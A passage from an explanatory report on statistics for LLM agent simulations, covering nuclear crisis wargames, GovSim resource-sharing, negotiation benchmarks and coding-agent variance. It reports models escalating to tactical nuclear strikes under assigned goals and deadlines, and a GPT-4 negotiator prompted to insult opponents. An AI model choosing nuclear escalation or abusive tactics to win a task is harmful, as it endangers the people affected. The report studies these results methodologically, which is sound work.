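Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, go further and call it a category error to treat a game between models as a wargame. They see wargames as a method for studying human judgment under pressure. In their view, games between models produce data about the models and are little evidence of how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. They consider Payne's work thoughtful and more careful than the headlines about it.

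League and Dawson accept that these games show more about models than about people, but they want to keep calling them wargames. They expect humans and AI systems to make strategic decisions together, which would make the models' behavior worth studying in its own right. Whether or not the games are called wargames, 95% is not an estimate of how often real crises would turn nuclear.

A study's results depend on its design even when it has far more runs. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulated conflicts among the United States, China and Russia. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when a side was about to lose a conventional war, and their use usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but he had also built insights from human exercises into the simulation, which makes the agreement weaker support for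 the results.

### Restraint until one side had an objective

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected escalation when they set up their own game. In it, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute that had turned into a military crisis. The models playing these states set their own goals and described their moves in their own words.

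In the first case, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

Each case had "just a few runs", which League and Dawson say is too few to distinguish between the possible explanations. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with Payne's results. If the true rate of nuclear use in the first two cases were 76%, the lower end of the interval for Payne's game, the probability of seeing no use in three runs of each case would be 0.24⁶, or about 1 in 5,000. Even with one run of each, it would be only 6%.

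The two studies also differ in several ways at once, which is a harder problem. Payne's models had stakes and victory conditions and chose from a list, while League and Dawson's had neither assigned goals nor a list in the first two cases. League and Dawson say they do not know which change mattered. They also do not name the model they used, which may be another difference. More runs of the same three cases would measure each rate more precisely but would not separate these causes.

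The comparison within their own study is cleaner, since the moves were freeform in all three cases and the main change in the third was Red's objective. It suggests that an assigned goal can lead to escalation even without a menu of moves. That is worth testing in an experiment, but so few runs of one dispute are weak evidence for a general conclusion.

### Where the escalation might come from

One explanation is that the models themselves caused the nuclear use. Payne's best evidence is that models behaved differently under the same instructions. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini climbed to 850 within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125. Payne also had the models play both states, and reports that their styles persisted on either side.

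These comparisons make it likely that the choice of model matters. They do not show that the models would escalate in a game that rewarded restraint. Every model faced the same incentives, which could have raised the rate of escalation for all of them and still left large differences between them.

Payne suggests that the models treated tactical nuclear weapons as ordinary tools because they may lack the fear that has helped to restrain human leaders. In Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, the nuclear security expert Tong Zhao similarly says that models may not understand stakes as humans perceive them.

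Panda and Reddie suggest that the cause lies in the models' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal with threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written on how to step back from a crisis or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible and acknowledge that it is uncertain how models weigh such influences.

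Some evidence fits their account. In the 2024 crisis game by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons far more often than the models with safety training. In separate Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game, and the model seemed to be reproducing the historical record. But if training text were enough to cause escalation, League and Dawson's first two cases should also have ended in nuclear use.

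League and Dawson suspect that the goals given to players contribute to nuclear use. A player told to win a territorial dispute may have no acceptable way to stop, while a player free to choose its aims can decide that peace is worth more than the territory. Payne's scenarios put pressure on players to win throughout. For example, in the race for minerals, whoever controls more territory on turn 15 wins everything. On that turn, GPT-5.2 weighed the danger of nuclear use against "certain strategic defeat" and chose a tactical strike.

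The remaining possible explanation is the menu of moves. Payne's list offers a model ten nuclear options on every turn, including turns when it might not otherwise have proposed one. Like the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, it also makes a model with a mixed plan pick a single option. But the list also included eight concessions that no model ever chose, so listing an option was not enough to make the models choose it.

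These explanations can all be true at once. A model may have learned from its training text that threats win disputes, and apply that lesson only when it has a dispute to win and a list of threats to choose from. The de-escalation prompt that Elbaum and Panter tested shows how strongly instructions can influence a model's existing tendency.

### Rerunning and rewording a crisis prompt

Free-form answers to the same prompt also vary, as Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found with five older models in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. Each model advised the US president in a crisis with China over Taiwan and could recommend anything. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, compared all 190 pairs and repeated this 20 times for each model.

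Shrivastava and colleagues scored each pair of texts with a language model that compares their meaning. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In a test on general-knowledge answers, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

All five models exceeded that level when they answered the same crisis prompt repeatedly. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the second recommended spending $200 million on automated defenses for the fleet and authorizing crews to use flares and sound cannons. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the variation, but not to the level that rephrasing alone would produce.

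To test the effect of wording, Shrivastava and colleagues wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran four of the models at temperature zero. The recommendations still differed in substance, though less than when the models answered one prompt repeatedly at temperature 1. For most of the models, rewording had about the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.2. Larger changes, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, usually had an effect similar to sampling at a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8.

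The scores measure differences in meaning, and two very different answers could be equally peaceful, so the scores cannot be converted into a range for the rate of nuclear use. They do show that the wording of a prompt is a source of variation that reruns leave out. Payne used one text for each of the seven scenarios, so the interval of 76.2% to 99.9% does not account for how the rate would change if those texts were reworded without changing their meaning.

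### The experiment that League and Dawson propose

League and Dawson want to begin with one model and one scenario and vary only whether players choose from a menu or write their own moves, and whether they receive a goal or set their own, which gives four combinations. They would keep the model version fixed, because an update by the developer halfway through could be mistaken for an effect of the game. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

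With 300 runs, each combination would have 75. The comparison between assigned and self-chosen goals could use all 300, with 150 on each side, and so could the comparison between menu and freeform moves. If nuclear use occurs in about half of the runs, the margin of error for each comparison is

1.96 × √(0.25/150 + 0.25/150) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a change as large as the one League and Dawson believe they saw. Whether a menu matters more when players also have an assigned goal is a harder question, because it depends on a difference between two differences. Its margin would be about 23 points.

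If nuclear use rose only with an assigned goal, the results of earlier studies would reflect the rules of their games at least as much as the models. If it stayed high in all four combinations, the model or its training would be the more likely cause. The experiment could not separate the effect of the model from that of its training, since a single model has only one training history.

League and Dawson leave that to later studies. One would change historical crises step by step to find when a model stops repeating what happened and starts responding to the situation. Another, the most expensive of the three, would repeat the work with models from several developers.

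## Comparing models or conditions with few runs

Most studies in this field, like the experiment League and Dawson propose, compare one model with another, or the same model with and without some change. Both rates are subject to chance error, so comparing them takes more runs than estimating either one alone.

### Fisher's exact test on GovSim's newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested whether a greedy outsider could break up a cooperating group. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months. A fifth then joined, with instructions to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs (53.3%) to 5 of 15 (33.3%).

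| | Survived | Collapsed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without newcomer | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| With newcomer | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 13 | 17 | 30 |

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the newcomer made no difference. In that case, 13 of the 30 runs would have survived anyway, and only luck decided how many of them fell in each row. There are C(30, 13) = 119,759,850 ways to choose which 13 runs survive. The number of ways that put 8 survivals in the first row and 5 in the second is

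C(15, 8) × C(15, 5) = 6,435 × 3,003 = 19,324,305,

so this split has a probability of 16.1%. More lopsided splits count too: 9 and 4 has a probability of 5.7%, 10 and 3 has 1.1%, and the rest add about 0.1%. Together these make 23.1%. A gap of the same size in the other direction would have been equally surprising, so the two-sided test doubles the total to 46.2%.

This is the p-value, which is 0.46 here. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Since 8 runs survived without the newcomer, the difference would have been significant only if at most one run had survived with the newcomer.

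Combining the Wilson intervals of the two rates gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from a 14-point rise in survival to a 48-point fall. The data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one, so the p-value of 0.46 does not show that the newcomer is harmless.

Splitting the runs by scenario makes the evidence somewhat stronger. All ten fishery runs survived, so they provide no evidence about the newcomer's effect on survival. The pasture survived in one of five runs without the newcomer and in none of the five with it. The river survived in two of five without the newcomer and in none with it. If the newcomer had no effect, the chance that the one pasture survival would fall in the runs without it is 1/2, and the chance that both river survivals would is 10/45. The chance of both results together is 1/9, which doubles to p = 0.22 for a two-sided test.

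The survival times are more informative. The published averages and standard deviations imply that no pasture or river run with the newcomer lasted past the fifth month. Average survival in the river fell from 9.2 months without the newcomer to 3.4 with it. A t-test that allows for unequal spreads in the two groups gives p of about 0.03 for the river and 0.35 for the pasture, although such tests are only approximate with five runs per group.

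Besides being joined by a newcomer, the original four agents were given an instruction, absent from the ordinary runs, saying that they cared about their village and its people. For the fishery, the appendix compares the newcomer runs with GPT-4-turbo's average catch of 108.8 tons. GPT-4o's own average was 71.4 tons, so the newcomer runs' 81.0 tons was an increase, not a decrease. The mix-up does not affect the survival counts, because both models survived every ordinary fishery run.

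### A deadline's effect on GPT-5.2

In Payne's nuclear crisis games, Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three games without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline. This difference is not statistically significant. Of the 20 ways to divide three wins among six games, two put all the wins in one condition, so the two-sided p is 2/20 = 0.10. No result from three games per condition can have a lower p. A complete reversal would give p = 0.03 with four games per condition and 0.008 with five.

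Adding the games against Gemini 3 Flash gives slightly stronger evidence of a change. GPT-5.2's record went from 0–4 without deadlines to 6–2 with them, while Claude's went from 6–0 to 2–4. Each change has a p-value of 0.06. The two results are not independent, because both include the six games between Claude and GPT-5.2. The mix of opponents also changed. Three of GPT-5.2's four games without a deadline were against Claude, the strongest player in those conditions, while five of its eight games with a deadline were against Gemini.

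The evidence on nuclear use is much stronger. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. These percentages correspond to 1 of 6 and 8 of 8. Fisher's test gives

p = C(6, 1) × C(8, 8) / C(14, 9) = 6 / 2,002 ≈ 0.003.

The six games are only five, because the percentages count GPT-5.2's game against itself twice. Comparing 1 of 5 with 8 of 8 raises p to 0.007, which is still small. A few runs can therefore support a claim about a very large effect.

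The exact 95% intervals for these two rates, 0.5% to 71.6% and 63.1% to 100%, overlap even though the difference is significant. Comparing two conditions therefore requires a test of the difference itself, since overlapping intervals do not prove that the conditions are the same. For the two true rates to be equal, the first would have to be near the top of its interval and the second near the bottom of its own, which would require two unlikely results at once.

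A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it does not show that the deadline caused it. The published comparison includes no scenario both with and without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the effect of time cannot be fully separated from the rest of the scenario, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

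That argument is weaker because several of the scenarios with deadlines also describe a threat to the state's survival, which could push a model toward nuclear weapons with or without a time limit. For a claim about deadlines in general, the scenario is the independent unit, and there are only seven. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of the three scenarios without a deadline and in all four with one, which gives p = 0.14. Playing the same scenarios with and without a time limit would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the threat, and five games of each kind might be enough to detect an effect this large.

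### How many runs a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Fisher's test needs about a tenth more runs, because with small counts it declares a difference significant less often than the 5% level allows. The last column gives the power of Fisher's test with 15 runs per condition, as in GovSim:

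| True rates | Runs per condition (formula) | Runs per condition (Fisher's test, approximate) | Power with 15 runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 91 | 103 | 10% |
| 10% and 5% | 432 | 474 | 0.6% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,671 | 5,065 | Less than 1 in a million |

The first row is close to the newcomer experiment. If the newcomer really lowered survival by 20 points, a study of this size would miss the effect nine times out of ten.

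Statistical power depends mostly on how many events a study records. In each of the three rows, the run counts from the formula would give the condition with the higher rate about 45 events. A study of a rare catastrophe therefore needs thousands of runs to collect a few dozen catastrophes. Testing whether a new prompt halves a 1% rate of nuclear war would take about 10,000 games in total.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises researchers to base this calculation on the smallest difference that would change a decision, and to choose that difference before seeing any results. Computing power afterwards from the observed difference is circular, because a small observed difference always produces low power, and the result adds no information beyond the p-value.

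### What repeated runs of coding agents show

The most extensive evidence on how much agents' results vary comes from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had agents try to fix reported problems in real software and used automated tests to check each fix. They combined three models with two sets of tools and two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the same 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

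The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten passes through the benchmark, depending on the combination. An improvement of two or three points, measured from a single pass of each version, may therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points at zero and 0.7 to 1.5 points at the temperatures the models' developers use or recommend. In one case, two attempts at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. With one set of tools, DeepSWE-preview also did worse at temperature zero, solving 20.4% of tasks compared with 31.4% at temperature 1.

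Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and a one-point improvement 36. Their formula, with σ for the standard deviation between passes and Δ for the difference to detect, is

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ]².

These small numbers of runs are too few for simulations of conflict. Each pass averages 500 tasks, so its standard deviation is only about 1.5 points. A crisis game produces a single yes-or-no outcome, with a standard deviation of 50 points when the rate is near 50%. The same formula then gives 98 games per condition to detect a 20-point difference, in line with the table above.

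The study measured success at coding, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents go to war. Its results on single tasks are a closer parallel to a single crisis. With its other set of tools, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. On more than a third of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could have shown either result.

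### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also distorts the differences that do reach significance. Suppose two models have true survival rates of 50% and 30%, and a study runs each 15 times. For the difference to be significant under Fisher's test, the observed gap must be at least five runs, or 33 points, and five is enough only if the weaker model never survives or the stronger one always does. If the weaker model survives three runs, the stronger one must survive at least ten. An observed gap equal to the true 20 points can never be significant in this study, so any significant gap will be larger than the true one.

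About one such study in ten would find a significant difference, and the average gap in those studies would be 50 points, two and a half times the true gap. This would happen even if every study were done correctly, because the difference reaches significance only in studies where luck made it look much larger than it is. If researchers mostly publish significant results, readers mostly see these inflated differences.

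Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They call a significant result that has the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. Sign errors are rare when the true difference is 20 percentage points, but if the true rates are 10% and 5%, about 2% of the significant results from 15 runs per condition would favor the wrong model.

Jarmak describes a test of coding agents in which one setup led another by 0.054 points overall on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.300 on one task. After three repetitions of every task, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task fell to zero. A single unusually low score had produced most of the original gap.

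The 80-point jump in GPT-5.2's nuclear use may also be an overestimate. The 13 games are good evidence that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often in the scenarios with deadlines, but poor evidence that the true difference is that large. Anyone repeating the experiment should assume a smaller effect and run more games.

### Many models and many measures

Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach

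1 − 0.95^k,

which is 40% for ten tests and 88% for 42. The 13 models in GovSim's main comparison form 78 pairs. If all of them were equally good and someone tested every pair, about four pairs could appear to differ. GovSim also reports six measures for each model, which would raise the number of tests to 468.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organizing agents that forecast real events, using 100 questions from a prediction market. Five setups form ten pairs, so each comparison needs a p-value below 0.005. The uncorrected intervals suggested that one setup differed from the others, but none of the pairwise differences was significant after the correction.

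Small studies may be unable to pass the corrected threshold whatever their results. With five runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value from Fisher's test is 0.008, which occurs when every run survives in one condition and none survives in the other. That is low enough to pass a threshold corrected for six tests, but not one corrected for seven.

The evidence that GPT-5.2's nuclear use changed with the deadline is borderline. Payne reports four nuclear thresholds and a win rate for each of three models, and any of these 15 figures could have changed with the deadline. The Bonferroni cutoff for 15 tests is 0.0033. The p-value of 0.003 passes and the p-value of 0.007 does not, so the conclusion depends on whether GPT-5.2's game against itself is counted once or twice. Bonferroni is too strict here, because a game that crosses one nuclear threshold has also crossed the lower ones, so the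 tests overlap heavily. But caution is still warranted, because this effect stood out among many. A new set of games, with this one comparison chosen in advance, would need no correction.

### GovSim's universalization result

The best-supported comparison in GovSim tests the effect of universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues told each agent, in one sentence added to its memory, that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a given amount, with the program filling in the correct limit. They report that groups survived four months longer on average with this addition (t-test, p < 0.001).

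The average gain of 4.2 months combines very different results. The appendix covers 14 models in three scenarios, with five runs for each of the 42 combinations. Piatti and colleagues averaged the gains over 40 of these, leaving out two that survived all twelve months even without the statement. In the fishery and the river, all five of Llama-3-70B's runs collapsed without the statement and all five survived with it, but its results in the pasture did not change. Llama-2-13B did not improve in any scenario. The row labelled GPT-4 uses GPT-4-turbo's results as its baseline, so it probably describes that model.

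The paper reports the p-value without the number of observations used to calculate it. If the test used every run, it compared 200 runs with the statement to 200 without, and treated five runs of the same model in the same scenario as independent. If it used one average per combination of model and scenario, it had 40 observations, but up to three of them came from each model. Either choice would overstate the evidence for a claim about language models in general, because a model that responds well to the statement in one scenario may do so in the others.

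The published averages allow a stricter test that gives each model a single number, its average gain across the three scenarios. The next table does the same for the six model families (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen, Claude and GPT) and for the three scenarios. The two combinations with no room to improve count as zero gain:

| Unit | Number of units | Average gain | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
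| Model | 14 | 4.0 months | 2.6 to 5.4 | Below 0.001 |
| Model family | 6 | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 6.3 | Below 0.01 |
| Scenario | 3 | 4.0 months | 1.5 to 6.6 | 0.02 |

The result holds under all three. Even a test that ignores the size of the gains gives p = 0.0002, because 13 of the 14 models improved and none got worse. Five runs per combination were enough here because the effect was large and appeared in many models. Finding it in many models is stronger evidence than many more runs of one model would have been.

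The cause of the improvement is less certain. The added sentence prompts agents to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also includes the exact sustainable catch, which many of the models could not calculate. In a separate test of that calculation for the fishery, Llama-3-8B was right 17% of the time and Claude-3 Haiku 9%, even when told to assume that everyone caught the same amount. The improvement may therefore come from being given the number and have little to do with moral reasoning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some groups only the number and others only the question of what would happen if everyone overfished.

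## Counting failed negotiations

Negotiations are short and take little compute to simulate, so bargaining studies often have more runs than fishery or crisis studies. Bianchi and colleagues ran 60 negotiations for each pairing. If 10% of those broke down, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. But more runs help only if researchers record breakdowns correctly, and some scoring methods leave them out.

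### Win rates that leave out breakdowns

Bianchi and colleagues introduced the NegotiationArena platform and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, all since replaced by newer models. In the platform's ultimatum game, one player starts with $100 and the other with nothing. They have up to eight rounds to agree on a split, and if they fail, neither gets anything. The player who ends with more money wins. Bianchi and colleagues leave ties out of the win rate, which therefore excludes both equal splits and failed negotiations.

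In 80 of these games, both players were GPT-4 and the second was told to be "cunning and sly" and to humiliate and insult its opponent. It won 82% of the games that had a winner, whereas without this persona the second player almost never got more than $50. Its average payoff was still only about $49, close to what it earned without the persona, because some games ended with no deal and paid nothing.

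The cunning player's average payoff of $49 gives a rough idea of how many games broke down. If the player earned d dollars on average in the games that ended in a deal, the share of breakdowns was 1 − 49/d. That is 18% if d was 60 and 30% if d was 70. Both shares are compatible with the 82% win rate.

An invented example shows how a win rate can rise while breakdowns double. A model plays 60 ultimatum games with an ordinary prompt and 60 with an aggressive one:

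| Result for the model | Ordinary prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, with $60 | 15 | 21 |
| Losses, with $40 | 15 | 9 |
| Equal splits, with $50 | 24 | 18 |
| Breakdowns, with $0 | 6 | 12 |
| Win rate, ties excluded | 50% | 70% |
| Breakdown rate | 10% | 20% |
| Average payoff | $45 | $42 |

The aggressive prompt has a much higher win rate but earns the model less money. The opponent's average falls even more, from $45 to $38. A researcher who counted the breakdowns would still need more games to show that the breakdown rates differ, because Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.20 for 6 breakdowns in 60 games against 12 in 60.

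Scoring only completed deals can change which agents come out ahead. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere, reports on a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other 180,098 times. A language model rated how warm each prompt was. In negotiations over several issues, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones when only completed deals counted, but more when all negotiations counted, because they reached deals more often. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from an agent named "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics, so it struggled to gain much.

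### Breakdown or correct refusal

A negotiation that ends without a deal has failed only if some deal would have benefited both sides. In NegotiationArena's sale game, the object cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, so ending without a sale was a failure. If the object had cost the seller 70, any sale would have left at least one of them worse off, and they would have been right not to trade.

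To tell the two apart, researchers have to know both sides' limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain over a price with a programmed opponent whose limit was hidden from the model but known to the researchers. Each model played 1,800 negotiations. A mutually beneficial price existed in 1,200 of them and did not exist in the other 600. The two groups give separate error rates:

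breakdown rate = negotiations without a deal where one was possible / all negotiations where one was possible

false-agreement rate = deals where none was possible / all negotiations where none was possible.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed 0.7% of the possible deals and never agreed to an impossible one. If Zhang and colleagues had pooled the negotiations where a deal was possible with those where it was not, they would have reported that 33.8% of its negotiations ended without a deal, even though nearly all of these were correct refusals. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, missed 47.8% of the possible deals. Only Qwen3.6-Plus made a false agreement, and it did so once in 600 negotiations. For the other twelve models, the upper bound on the false-agreement rate is 0.5%.

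A model that rarely fails to reach a deal can still be a poor negotiator. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals but kept only 52% of the available gain, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with every offer also closed 99.9%, and kept 39%. GLM-5.1 missed 4.9% of the possible deals but kept 69% of the gain overall because it got better terms in the deals it closed. Benchmarks should therefore report breakdown rates alongside a measure of what the deals were worth.

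### Plans that never reached a vote

In negotiations among three or more parties, a refusal can be correct even when the negotiation fails. Ali describes a game in which three representatives would get 41, 42 and 42 points for their groups if no plan passed. The second asked for a plan that gave the groups 51, 58 and 60. The first, who was the only one able to put a plan to a vote, instead offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no because its group would have received nine points fewer than with no plan. No plan passed, so the groups got 41, 42 and 42.

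This game counts as a breakdown because two of its four plans would have left all three groups better off. The second representative had asked for a deal that helped everyone, though from the voting record alone it would seem to have blocked one.

All 60 games in Ali's final experiment had this structure, with Qwen3-Next-80B playing every role. In each game, only one of the proposer's two copies saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The number of games that ended in a plan benefiting everyone rose from 6 without these counts to 31 with them, so the breakdown rate fell from 90% to 48%.

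In every negotiation that failed, the proposer could have offered a plan that would have passed but didn't. In all 60 games, the representative at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Across both versions, the proposers offered such a plan in 37 negotiations, and the voters approved it every time. In the other 83, the proposer's plan would have hurt the representative who had asked, and that representative vetoed it.

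The counts helped, but the proposer still put a mutually beneficial plan to the vote only about half the time, roughly what it would have achieved by choosing one of the four plans at random. Without the counts, it did far worse than random choice. Offering the requested plan would have put a mutually beneficial plan to the vote in all 60 games.

Pairing makes 60 games informative because each game serves as its own comparison:

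| Was a mutually beneficial plan adopted? | Games |
|---|---|
| Only with the counts | 26 |
| Only without the counts | 1 |
| In both versions | 5 |
| In neither version | 28 |

The 33 games with the same result in both versions do not favor either one. If the counts made no difference, the other 27 would be equally likely to go either way, like coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 26 to 1 is

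2 × (27 + 1) / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.0000004.

Ali reports an increase of 41.7 percentage points in mutually beneficial agreements, with a conservative 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5.

The gain in precision from pairing can be calculated. With b and c for the numbers of games that went one way and the other, and n for the number of pairs, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For Ali's experiment this is 6.8 points, compared with 7.5 if the two versions had used unrelated games. The 60 pairs are therefore about as informative as 74 unrelated games per version. The gain is modest because so few games succeeded in both versions. It would be larger if the same games tended to succeed or fail in both. The result is strong mainly because the effect is large.

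In an earlier experiment with 60 different games, mutually beneficial agreements rose from 1 to 37 when the proposer saw the counts. Only that proposer also saw a repeated reminder that an offer needed three yes votes, so either could have caused the increase. The final experiment gave both copies the reminder, so it could not explain the difference between them. Ali arrived at this design after several rounds of testing and did not correct for the number of comparisons, but the p-value would stay far below 0.05 even after a correction for 1,000 tests. The result still comes from one model with known payoffs, four plans and a single final offer, and the proposer may simply have picked a plan marked "3".

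Ali's separate study of voting rules shows that a deal rate can be misleading. Its 12 games with conflicting interests produced 24 final offers under each rule, of which 15 passed under majority rule and 2 under unanimity. All 15 plans adopted under majority rule left one group worse off than the fallback, while both plans adopted under unanimity benefited everyone. Counting every adopted plan as a success would make majority rule look far better despite those losses.

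### Agreements that the parser missed

Ali's agents chose from fixed options, so there is little doubt about what they did. When agents bargain in ordinary language, a program called a parser has to find the outcome in the text and can get it wrong.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. In 30 free-form negotiations between copies of a small Llama model, the parser recorded three failures. Albayaydh and Zhao read those three transcripts. In one, the agents had settled on 60 units of one good and 40 of the other, but neither had written the word "ACCEPT". In another, an agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the division, but the parser only recognized it on a line of its own. In the third, the only real failure, an agent made a new proposal and accepted it itself.

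The corrected count is one failure in 30 negotiations, a rate of 3.3% instead of 10%. Albayaydh and Zhao had scored an earlier set of 30 with a more error-prone parser and found a failure rate of 30%. Some of the drop between the two sets may be chance, since they were separate runs.

The errors also distorted a comparison. When the agents had to write their offers in a fixed format that a program can read reliably, all 30 negotiations succeeded. This differs significantly from the nine failures the first parser counted (p = 0.002), but not from the one real failure (p = 1). Much of the fixed format's apparent effect on the agents' success rate therefore came from making agreements easier for the parser to recognize.

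Albayaydh and Zhao read only the recorded failures, so the 27 recorded successes could still include breakdowns. Bianchi and colleagues describe such a breakdown in an ultimatum game, where Claude 2.1 accepted a trade in which it would hand over $10, although it had no money. A parser that checks only for an acceptance would record that as a deal.

In another task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao had not saved the conversations, so they could only infer from the code that the likely causes of the failures were the task's strict format and its difficulty.

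### Scoring a six-party negotiation

The rules for scoring a run can matter as much as the parser. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats and extends a 2024 benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Six parties negotiate over five issues, such as the height of a building. A deal is acceptable if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, reach their minimum scores. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals are acceptable. After 24 rounds, the first party proposes a final deal. Acceptable deals always exist, so every run that ends without one is a breakdown.

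In their replication, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found two features of the original scoring program that could inflate the success rate. If the first party's final proposal was unreadable, the program used that party's last readable one. The program also lowered the first party's minimum score by 10 points, so more deals counted as acceptable. They corrected the first feature and did not apply the second.

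In their own scoring, they leave out runs in which a model's public reply is unreadable and log these separately as failures. Suppose 12 of 20 runs end in a deal, 4 break down and 4 are unreadable. The success rate is 75% without the unreadable runs and 60% with them. The first figure may be a fairer measure of bargaining skill, but a company whose agent sends unreadable messages still ends without a deal. A study should therefore report the number of deals, breakdowns and unreadable runs.

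Each model played each game 20 times. These are the shares of runs that ended in an acceptable deal:

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Basic, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not support a general ranking of models, because the results depend so heavily on the game. Some of the changes in rank could be chance, such as Mistral-Small's lead over Qwen in Game 2 (8 successes against 6, p = 0.74). But Mistral-Small's fall from 16 successes in the basic game to none in Game 3 is far too large to be chance. In half of its Game 3 runs, the first party proposed an acceptable deal before ending with an unacceptable one, so counting any acceptable proposal as a success would have given Mistral-Small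 50% instead of 0%.

The replication also tried 16 combinations of prompt instructions in the basic game, again with 20 runs each. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%. If the instructions made no difference, 16 such rates would typically span about 39 percentage points, so the instructions probably mattered. Qwen's rate ranged from 80% to 95%, a narrower spread than chance alone would usually produce, so the instructions that scored highest for Qwen probably did so mostly by luck.

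### How a 1% coding error hides a 0.1% breakdown rate

Coding errors are especially harmful when breakdowns are rare. With p for the true breakdown rate, m for the share of breakdowns that a program records as deals and f for the share of deals that it records as breakdowns,

observed rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f.

Let the true rate be 0.1% and both kinds of error 1%. Then

0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01098,

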